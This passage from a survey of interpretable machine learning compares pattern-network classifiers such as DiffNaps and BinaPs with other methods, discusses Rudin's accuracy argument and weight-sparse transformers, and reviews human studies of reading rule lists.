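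Iwashita and colleagues tested patterns of up to five conditions on six small datasets, always separating one class from the rest. Random forests scored higher on at least six of the classes, though usually by very little, which contradicts their claim that the pattern model performed best on all datasets. The pattern model sometimes won by a wide margin, as with its F1 score of 0.70 against 0.37 for a rare type of glass, but some classes have so few examples that a handful of cases can produce such a gap. The comparison includes neither boosted trees nor neural networks, and the paper does not report how many patterns kept a nonzero weight.

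The results show that a feature's absence can matter. Without negated features, the F1 score fell from 0.59 to 0.42 for one class of yeast proteins and from 0.66 to 0.54 for another. Scores for two types of glass were slightly better without them. These effects are much larger than those Wei and Zhu found, and they suggest that analysts should at least try complement columns with DiffNaps.

### Rudin's argument that accuracy need not suffer

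Rudin has given the best-known argument that readable models need not be less accurate on tables of meaningful features. It has four premises:

1. Each column already means something, so the model does not need many layers to build useful features from raw measurements.
2. The data allow many different models that predict about equally well.
3. A large and varied set of good models probably includes a readable one.
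4. Analysts can find that model with a reasonable amount of computing.

If all four hold, an analyst can have a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy. Rudin adds that people who can read a model can also find and correct faults in their data. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they keep the data fixed.

#### Do many models predict equally well?

On some datasets, simple models perform almost as well as opaque ones. On the income data, logistic regression, a single decision tree, RRL, an ordinary neural network and XGBoost are all within one percentage point of each other. In the 2023 comparison, for Alzheimer's disease, logistic regression is less than one point behind the best model. Such data are noisy because people with the same recorded features can have different outcomes, and no model can predict the difference.

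On the chess data, by contrast, accuracy ranges from 36% for logistic regression to 85% for XGBoost. The task is to predict how many moves a win will take, which follows exactly from the position of the pieces. Since no noise limits accuracy, more flexible models keep improving on simpler ones. The second premise is therefore most plausible for medicine, lending and criminal justice, the areas Rudin cares about most.

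#### Is one of them readable?

Whether a readable model can match an opaque one's accuracy depends on what counts as readable. Linear models fall short on chess, and in the pneumonia project neural networks clearly outperformed logistic regression. If large sets of rules also count as readable, RRL matches opaque models to within about a point on all 14 datasets of the 2023 comparison.

Some of those rule sets are barely readable. On the Facebook data, RRL is 2.5 points more accurate than XGBoost, but its rules have 38 conditions on average. The difficulty of the task leads to longer rules instead of lower accuracy, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would make RRL's transparency appear to have no drawback.

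#### Can analysts find it?

The logical perceptron shows that training can fail to find a good readable model even when one exists. The same architecture, after rounding, scored 47 or 87 depending on how Wang and colleagues trained it. Before the recent invention of gradient grafting and random binarization, a researcher could easily have blamed the rules for a failure of training. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since RRL took between 16 seconds and seven and a half hours per dataset on one graphics processor.

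The results support Rudin's conclusion for tabular data to within about one percentage point, if the reader accepts a long list of rules. They don't establish it for DiffNaps, which has only one layer of patterns, no negation and no constant term, and must also reconstruct the data.

#### Pixels, sound and raw text

The argument fails when single features mean nothing on their own. A pixel in the corner of a photograph can be part of a sleeve, a shadow or the background. RRL reaches 89% on clothing images, only 1.5 points less than XGBoost, but this comparison is misleading because XGBoost also treats the image as a table of 784 unrelated numbers. A network that uses the arrangement of the pixels gets about 94% on the same images, judging by Chan and colleagues' results. The rules for these images have 35 conditions on average, each about the brightness of one pixel.

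Sound has the same problem, since a single value in a recording carries no meaning. The smartphone activity data avoid it, but only because engineers first summarised the raw motion signals in 561 features. These features made a readable model possible, and even logistic regression is 98% accurate on them.

In text, single words have meaning, so a pattern such as {refund, broken} can be useful. But a list of the words present loses their order, so "the dog bit the man" looks the same as "the man bit the dog". Models that process raw text need to represent such relations, and making these models readable has so far reduced accuracy far more than it has for models of tabular data.

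### Weight-sparse transformers

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of accuracy in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be 0, so that each unit has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They started with a dense network, in which every weight may be nonzero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to 0, and they gradually lowered the share of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training.

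To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do it well with all other units fixed at their average values. A circuit with fewer connections should be easier to understand.

A sparse model had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well, as measured by cross-entropy loss on the next piece of code. Removing the sparse model's circuits badly impaired its performance on the tasks, so the model relies on them.

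Sparsity and size have different effects:

| Change | Prediction of code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number of weights | worse | smaller |
| More weights in total, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |

The first row shows a direct trade-off between performance and readability. The second row shows that designers can reduce this trade-off by making the network larger, because the same number of connections can then be spread over more units. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to reach the level of leading models. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

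The smallest circuits are about as easy to follow as a pattern network. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened and another records whether it is single or double. A later part of the network copies that information to the end of the string. Even so, each of the three circuits examined by hand took a researcher roughly a day to understand.

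#### Rounding activations to two values

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the units in these circuits could work like pattern units, which are either on or off. They gave each unit two permitted values and a threshold halfway between them. Training then gradually replaced the unit's normal output with a step between the two values.

Rounding units to on or off often worked, though the results were noisy. It worked better in larger models with the same number of nonzero weights, and in models with more nonzero weights, even though the latter had larger circuits. Making a network sparser therefore shrinks its circuits but tends to make its units harder to round.

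Some units were hard to replace with on-off units because the strength of their activation carried information. In the circuit that tracks brackets, one unit has different activation levels for code outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. A pattern layer would need at least two units to represent these three levels. The activation of other units grows steadily as the text gets longer, and no small number of on-off units could replace them exactly.

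## How far a human reader can check the patterns

The rule that gave asthma patients a lower risk of dying from pneumonia was easy to read, agreed with the hospital records and described what the model really did, but it was still dangerous. Someone who checks a pattern therefore has four separate questions to answer:

| Question | How to answer it | Is the answer exact? |
|---|---|---|
| What does the unit compute? | Read its features, threshold and class weights | Yes, for every possible case |
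| Does the pattern hold in the data? | Count the rows that contain it in each class | Yes, but only for those rows |
| Does the printed list match the running network? | Run both on the same rows and compare | Yes, for the rows compared |
| Does the pattern mean anything in the world? | Ask an expert or run a new experiment | No |

The design of a pattern network guarantees only that a reader can work out exactly what each unit computes, even for combinations of features that never occurred in the data. Counting the rows that match a pattern is also exact, but a pattern that holds in the training data may fail on new cases. Whether the list of patterns matches the network depends on how the analyst prepared it. Interpreting a pattern also requires knowledge that the data don't contain.

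### Planted patterns

Nobody knows which patterns a method should find in real data, so researchers also create artificial data, plant patterns in it, and measure how many the method recovers.

Fischer and Vreeken planted patterns of 2 to 10 random features, each in about 5% of the rows, and then flipped a small share of all entries. A returned pattern counted as correct only if it matched a planted one exactly. With 100 patterns and 0.1% of entries flipped, BinaPs recovered 75% of the patterns from 1,000 rows and nearly all of them from a few thousand.

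Some of the errors at 1,000 rows were combinations of planted patterns that often occurred together by chance. Two patterns that each appear in 50 random rows out of 1,000 share 2.5 rows on average, but 100 patterns form 4,950 pairs, and a few of those share eight rows or more. A reader could confirm by counting rows that such a combination is unusually common in this data, but would be wrong to expect the same in new data.

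BinaPs also did well in larger tests, with 100,000 rows and up to 5,000 patterns. In the noisiest test, Fischer and Vreeken flipped 5% of the entries, which made the noise as strong as the signal. BinaPs and Asso still recovered the planted patterns, while Slim and Desc returned many false ones.

Walter and colleagues made the task harder for DiffNaps. Their class-specific patterns have 5 to 15 features, and a row with such a pattern belongs to the pattern's class only 90% of the time. They also added ten random 1s to every row and deleted 2.5% of the planted 1s. Exact matching is too strict for such data because it would count a list with nine of ten planted features as a complete failure.

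They therefore used a measure called soft F1. It rests on the Jaccard similarity *J* of two patterns, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If *D* is the set of discovered patterns and *G* the set of planted ones, then

soft precision = (1/|*D*|) Σ max *J*(*d*, *g*), summed over all *d* in *D*, with the maximum over *g*

soft recall = (1/|*G*|) Σ max *J*(*d*, *g*), summed over all *g* in *G*, with the maximum over *d*

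soft F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the planted pattern is {fever, cough, fatigue} and the method returns {fever, cough, rash}. The patterns share two of their four distinct features, so *J* is 0.5. With no other patterns, precision, recall and soft F1 are all 0.5, whereas exact matching would give 0. If the method also returned {headache, nausea}, which shares no features with the planted pattern, precision would fall to 0.25 and soft F1 to 0.33.

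Walter and colleagues varied the number of features from 100 to 100,000. DiffNaps recovered the patterns well throughout, though its performance declined slowly at the highest feature counts. The best competing method, Premise, which looks for a compact set of patterns that describes the class labels, scored about 0.5 and ran out of time above 20,000 features. RRL, the rule network that came close to opaque models in accuracy, recovered only small parts of the patterns, which is the clearest sign that a model can predict accurately without describing the patterns completely.

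DiffNaps also had about equal precision and recall, while the methods it was compared with had much lower precision than recall. Precision matters more to someone reading the list, because it measures how closely the average listed pattern matches a real one.

In another test, Walter and colleagues deleted between 0% and 60% of the planted 1s. DiffNaps was nearly unaffected up to 20%. With 20% deleted, only 11% of the rows with a planted ten-feature pattern still contain all ten features, so a method has to reconstruct the pattern from incomplete copies. Premise got worse quickly even with few deletions, and decision trees and both rule learners scored close to 0. When Walter and colleagues instead added up to 100 random 1s to each row, DiffNaps had the best average score, though Premise's scores varied less.

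Chataing and colleagues got lower scores when they ran DiffNaps on similar data, so the results may depend on the settings and on how much noise the average includes.

These experiments show that training can find patterns in data built from patterns, but real genes and symptoms depend on each other in ways that don't form separate lists. Soft F1 also doesn't measure the thresholds, so a unit with the right nine genes would get a perfect score even if it fired when any two of them were present.

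### The score for real data

For real data, Walter and colleagues use a score that combines coverage and specificity. They compute it in four steps:

1. For each pattern, find its specificity, which is the share of the rows containing it that belong to its class.
2. Drop patterns whose specificity is less than 10 percentage points above 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes.
3. For a cut-off *q*, keep the patterns with a specificity above *q*. Find the share of each class's rows that contain at least one of that class's remaining patterns, and average these shares over the classes.
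4. Repeat this for every *q* from 0 to 1, plot the average coverage against *q*, and take the area under the curve.

For example, a flu pattern might cover 50% of flu patients with a specificity of 0.9, and a dengue pattern 80% of dengue patients with a specificity of 0.7. Up to a specificity cut-off of 0.7, both patterns count and the average coverage is 65%. From 0.7 to 0.9, only the flu pattern counts, so the average falls to 25%. Above 0.9, neither counts. The score is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.505.

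| Data | Classes | DiffNaps patterns | Mean length | Score | Best rival: score (patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (Cardio) | 2 | 14 | 2 | 0.56 | Decision tree: 0.62 (7,000) |
| Symptoms (Disease) | 41 | 838 | 2 | 0.84 | Premise: 0.84 (187) |
| Tumour or healthy breast tissue (BRCA-N) | 2 | 146 | 9 | 0.91 | SPuManTE: 0.95 (4,000) |
| Breast cancer subtypes (BRCA-S) | 4 | about 1,000 | 2 | 0.86 | Decision tree: 0.31 (22) |
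| Human populations (Genomes) | 6 | 732 | 7 | 0.77 | Decision tree: 0.46 (127) |

DiffNaps does best by far on the subtypes and the genomes. On heart disease it scores slightly lower than the decision tree, but it uses 14 patterns instead of 7,000. SPuManTE, which searches for statistically significant patterns, scores higher than DiffNaps on breast tissue, even though Walter and colleagues had to limit it to 50 samples to keep it from running out of memory. On the 41 diseases, Premise gets the same score as DiffNaps with less than a quarter as many patterns, so their table doesn't support their claim that DiffNaps is best by a wide margin.

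The score makes some of these results look better than they are. With two classes, step 2 removes only patterns with a specificity below 0.6, and every pattern that survives counts in full for all cut-offs up to 0.6. A list of patterns that are right 61% of the time and together cover everyone would therefore score 0.61, which is more than DiffNaps gets on heart disease. With 41 classes, step 2 removes patterns below about 0.12, so patterns that barely pass would score only about 0.12. This makes a score of 0.84 stronger evidence of good patterns with 41 diseases than with two classes.

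Walter and colleagues also don't mention using separate test rows for this score. That matters most for the breast tissue data, which have 222 samples and some 20,000 genes. Two unrelated genes that are each active in a quarter of the samples are both active in about 14. The chance that all 14 come from the same class is roughly 1 in 12,000. But 20,000 genes form 200 million pairs, so more than 10,000 pairs would look perfectly specific to one class by chance. An analyst can guard against this by counting each pattern again in samples left out of training.

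Training the network again is another check, because a pattern that appears in only one run deserves less trust. Diop and Plantevit build this into DiffInt, which gives every range an importance between 0 and 1. The importance is the product of how well normal records fit the range, how narrow the range is and how little its edges move between training runs. On DiffInt's scale from -1 to 1, a range with a half-width of 0.4, a fit of 0.9 and edges that never move gets 0.9 × (1 - 0.4/2) × 1 = 0.72. Calculating it doesn't require labels, so an auditor can use it to decide which ranges to read first. Walter and colleagues give one list per real dataset and don't say how much it changes from run to run.

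### Whether anyone can read 838 patterns

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, proposes three measures of the work needed to check a classifier: the number of nonzero weights, the number of conditions a reviewer must read to check the whole model, and the average number of conditions behind a single prediction. If each listed feature counts as one condition, the DiffNaps lists have about 28 conditions for heart disease, about 1,300 for breast tissue, about 1,700 for the 41 diseases and about 5,100 for the genome data. Krishnamoorthy counted over 12,000 conditions for an additive model trained on 30 features of breast tumours, a type of model that researchers usually call interpretable.

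A doctor who spent ten seconds on each of the 838 patterns would finish in about two hours and 20 minutes. The 187 patterns from Premise would take about half an hour. Even the longer review is a reasonable amount of work before a hospital starts using a diagnostic program, and it might be enough to catch a single absurd pattern. But the doctor would also have to consider 34,358 class weights, one for each pattern and disease, and 350,703 pairs of patterns that might overlap, which is too much for anyone to check by reading.

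Someone interested in one disease has less to read. Each disease would have about 20 patterns if none were shared, but in Chataing and colleagues' run on these data, several diseases shared many of the patterns, so the list for one disease could be much longer.

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) argues that people affected by a decision need a short explanation of it, and that one to three features are often enough to provide one, even for a large model. Pattern networks can explain single decisions in a similar way. If a patient has seven symptoms, at most 21 two-symptom patterns can be present, because seven symptoms form 21 pairs. Krishnamoorthy warns that even 10 to 20 overlapping rules are hard to sum up when some count for a class and some against it. Still, a doctor could examine the reasons for one diagnosis on a single page. This helps a regulator much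 less, because the regulator has to approve the program for all patients.

### Whether the list matches the network

The score for real data counts a pattern as present only when all its features are present, but the unit may fire when fewer are. A reader could therefore confirm every score in the table and still not know when the units fire. For an exact check, each pattern needs to be printed with its firing threshold, its weights for all classes, and its support in each class.

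Here is what such an entry could look like for pattern C from the flu and dengue example, with invented counts for 100 patients with each disease:

| Entry for pattern C | Flu | Dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Class weight | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Patients with all four features (fever, headache, fatigue, joint pain) | 2 | 12 |
| Patients with at least two of the four, for whom the unit fires | 70 | 81 |

C's unit fires almost as often for flu as for dengue, and its nearly equal class weights reflect this. Support alone would make C look like strong evidence of dengue, because the full pattern is six times as common in dengue as in flu. An entry should therefore give both how often the full pattern occurs and how often the unit fires.

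If the entries in the printed list are complete, a short program can recompute any prediction from them. The program and the network will agree on every possible case if the network uses exactly the printed features, thresholds and weights, because the classifier has no other parts. If the printed weights are rounded but the network's are not, the analyst can run both on the same rows and report how often they disagree. Walter and colleagues don't report this figure for DiffNaps.

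*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how much a mismatch matters to people. Participants saw highlighted regions that supposedly showed why an AI had classified a curve as it did. The highlights were correct in 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of cases, depending on the group. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to describe the AI's rule, which depended on local peaks or troughs. In the two groups with the most accurate highlights, 14 and 17 people could do it, compared with four and two in the other groups.

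A few wrong explanations did no visible harm, but a larger share left almost everyone unable to state the rule. The researchers treat this measure as exploratory, and highlights on a curve are very different from feature lists. Still, pattern lists without thresholds could be wrong far more often than the worst explanations in this experiment. If a unit fires when at least two of nine features are present and a reader assumes it needs all nine, the reader is wrong about 501 of the 512 possible combinations.

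### Whether the patterns mean anything

Readers can check some patterns without expert knowledge. In the grocery data, for example, BinaPs found {pizza, Caesar salad, hummus wrap, filled wrap}, which are easily recognisable as ready-made meals.

The patterns in the human genomes are harder to judge. Most are blocks of neighbouring genetic variants, which is encouraging because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. But BinaPs often returned two patterns for the same block, one with the rare variants on the first of a person's two copies of the chromosome and one with them on the second. Fischer and Vreeken leave it to experts to decide whether this has a biological meaning or results from phasing, the data-processing step that assigns variants to the two copies. If the order of the copies is arbitrary, both patterns hold in the data, but the difference between them has no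 biological meaning.

#### The breast cancer patterns

Walter and colleagues compared their breast cancer patterns with KEGG, a hand-curated database of pathways, which are groups of genes or molecules that work together in a cell. They tested whether a set of genes overlapped with a pathway more than expected by chance, and counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

Suppose a pathway contains 200 of 20,000 genes. Nine genes drawn at random include at least one from the pathway 8.6% of the time and at least two 0.3% of the time. A nine-gene pattern would therefore pass the test with two genes from this pathway, but not with one.

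The genes from all patterns of a class were first pooled. Those from the tumour patterns were linked to MAPK and WNT signalling, two pathways known to drive cancer. Those from the healthy-tissue patterns were linked to the breakdown of fat and to PPAR signalling, and earlier studies had found that breast cancer disrupts both.

This is good evidence that DiffNaps picks relevant genes, but weaker evidence for the patterns themselves, because pooling discards the information about which genes belong together. Any method that found genes that differ between tumours and healthy tissue might have passed. Healthy breast tissue also contains a lot of fat, so the genes in the fat pathway may reflect only that the healthy samples had more fat cells.

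Tests of single patterns are more informative. Walter and colleagues write that many patterns matched general pathways and some matched specific ones, such as PPAR. But many others were too small to test or contained genes that KEGG doesn't cover. They don't say how many of the 146 patterns they could test, or how many of those matched a pathway.

They also don't mention correcting for the number of tests. An analyst who compares one pattern with 300 pathways at a cut-off of 0.05 can expect up to 15 significant results by chance. Walter and colleagues blame the many redundant patterns from older pattern miners partly on a lack of such corrections.

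The results for cancer subtypes rely more on interpretation. Patterns for luminal A, a subtype without the HER2 receptor, were linked to a disease of the heart muscle. Walter and colleagues point out that a drug against HER2 can cause this disease. Patterns for luminal B were linked to sphingolipids, a class of fats that helps tumours with oestrogen receptors to grow. But by the paper's definition, luminal A tumours have oestrogen receptors too, so this doesn't explain why the patterns are typical of luminal B. Experts can probably find some connection between breast cancer and most pathways once they know the result. The interpretations would be more convincing if experts could tell unlabelled DiffNaps patterns from random gene lists.

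Walter and colleagues are most excited by the patterns that KEGG cannot explain, because these might reveal new biology. They describe the breast cancer patterns as highly specific, with average log-odds of about 8 on one dataset and 5 on the other. According to their appendix, this is the natural logarithm of how many times more common a pattern is in its class than outside it, so a value of 8 would mean about 3,000 times more common. But the formula skips patterns that never occur outside their class, and the larger dataset has only 222 samples. Any pattern it counts must therefore occur in at least one of at most 221 samples outside its class, which limits the ratio to 221, so the 8 must come from some other calculation.

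A detailed analysis with oncologists was left to future work. Until experts have examined the unexplained patterns, a reader can confirm what the patterns contain and how often they occur, but not whether they are important.

### How well people read rules

#### Recent experiments

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) ran the closest test of a pattern unit in *How Simple Can It Get?*. They trained a loan-default classifier, a single equation with 42 features, and simplified it into four forms: a shorter equation, a rule in words, a points scorecard, and a tally. The tally flags a loan when at least six of seven conditions hold, such as a low last payment, so it works like a pattern unit with a threshold of six. They derived the same four forms from an online-fraud classifier.

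Thirty-six people answered questions about these forms. In 92% to 100% of answers, they correctly stated how a given condition affected the prediction. They found the three simpler forms easier than the equation, but disagreed about which they would use. AI researchers chose the scorecard or the tally in 72% of cases, while people who worked in finance or risk did so in only 29% and mostly preferred the rule in words.

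People can understand a rule perfectly without being able to tell that it predicts poorly, and participants did not see how well each form predicted. On the loan data, the tally scored 0.30, compared with 0.89 for the short equation and 0.10 for guessing. Some of the gap between the tally and the equation is avoidable, because Lumadjeng and colleagues split each feature at its median instead of looking for the best threshold.

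In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict an AI's answers about mushrooms and wines, each described by six attributes. Participants saw a small decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or a mixture. The explanations agreed with the AI in 90% of cases, so someone who followed them perfectly would have scored about 90%.

| Task | Decision tree | Weights |
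|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Mushrooms, explanation hidden | 63.9% | – |
| Wines, explanation visible | 74.8% | – |
| Wines, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wines, change one attribute to reverse the answer | 26.8% | 43.6% |

People used the trees well while they could see them but remembered them poorly, and found weights easier to remember. Larger trees and longer lists of weights made no significant difference, though the largest tree had only three levels. Readers of a pattern network need both skills, because they must work out which patterns are present and then add up weights. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to tell a rejected applicant what to change.

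#### Length and number of rules

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the most careful experiment on length. The researchers invented rules about the meals and medicines of aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and varied the number of rules from 2 to 10. Each additional rule added about one second to the time people needed, and each additional term at the end of a rule added about two seconds. The effect of length on time was statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which may be why only the time increased.

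New concepts slowed people down more. Lage and colleagues sometimes defined a combination of inputs and used it in several rules, and each such combination added about six seconds. Surprisingly, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the combination had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out. A pattern is also a combination of inputs, so an analyst should print its features next to the class weights instead of using a label like "pattern 17" that readers have to look up.

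Smaller studies mostly found that people take longer to use models with more rules. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 students made predictions with five kinds of rule-based models, and they took less than half as long with the most compact kind as with two of the others. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people worked with a list of 20 short rules and needed extra time whenever they had to compare several rules.

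The form of the rules matters too, but study results differ on which is best. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites one experiment in which decision trees worked better than tables and another in which written rules worked better than both. It also cites evidence that people read independent rules faster and more accurately than chains of "if, else if, else". That evidence favours pattern networks, because their patterns have no order.

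#### Misreadings and trust

One of the nine people in the *RuleMatrix* study had trouble understanding that all the conditions of a rule must hold. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), the most common mistake with "and" is to read it as a union, so that "fever and cough" covers everyone with either symptom. This mistake is easy to make with pattern lists too. If a list doesn't give thresholds, it is also easy to misread a unit that needs two of four features as an AND or an OR, when it is neither.

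The same review notes that this mistake makes rules with more conditions seem more plausible, even though adding a condition to an AND can never increase the number of cases it covers. A list of nine genes may therefore impress a reader more than a list of two for no good reason. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) calls the evidence on model size and interpretability limited and conflicting, partly because studies don't separate understanding a rule from finding it plausible.

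More trust is not always better. Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical software in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the software too much. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a case in which greater trust did not make decisions more accurate, and reports that studies of explanations often contradict each other on trust, understanding and performance.

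#### How far the studies apply to pattern networks

None of these experiments tested a pattern layer. Their longest list had 20 rules, so of the five DiffNaps lists, only the one for heart disease, with 14 patterns, is within the range tested. The two largest experiments also left out many people. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 who failed simple questions about the explanations, and Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others got practice questions wrong. Doctors and biologists may do better than these participants because they know the subject, or worse if they see what they expect.

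The experiments also mostly asked people to apply rules, whereas in the pneumonia project someone had to notice that a rule was wrong. To test this directly, researchers could plant a misleading feature like asthma in medical data, train a pattern network on the data and show doctors the patterns it learned. Some doctors would see only the features in each pattern, and others would also see the thresholds, class weights and counts. The researchers would then record how many doctors in each group found the fault, and how many patterns they could read before they started to miss it.
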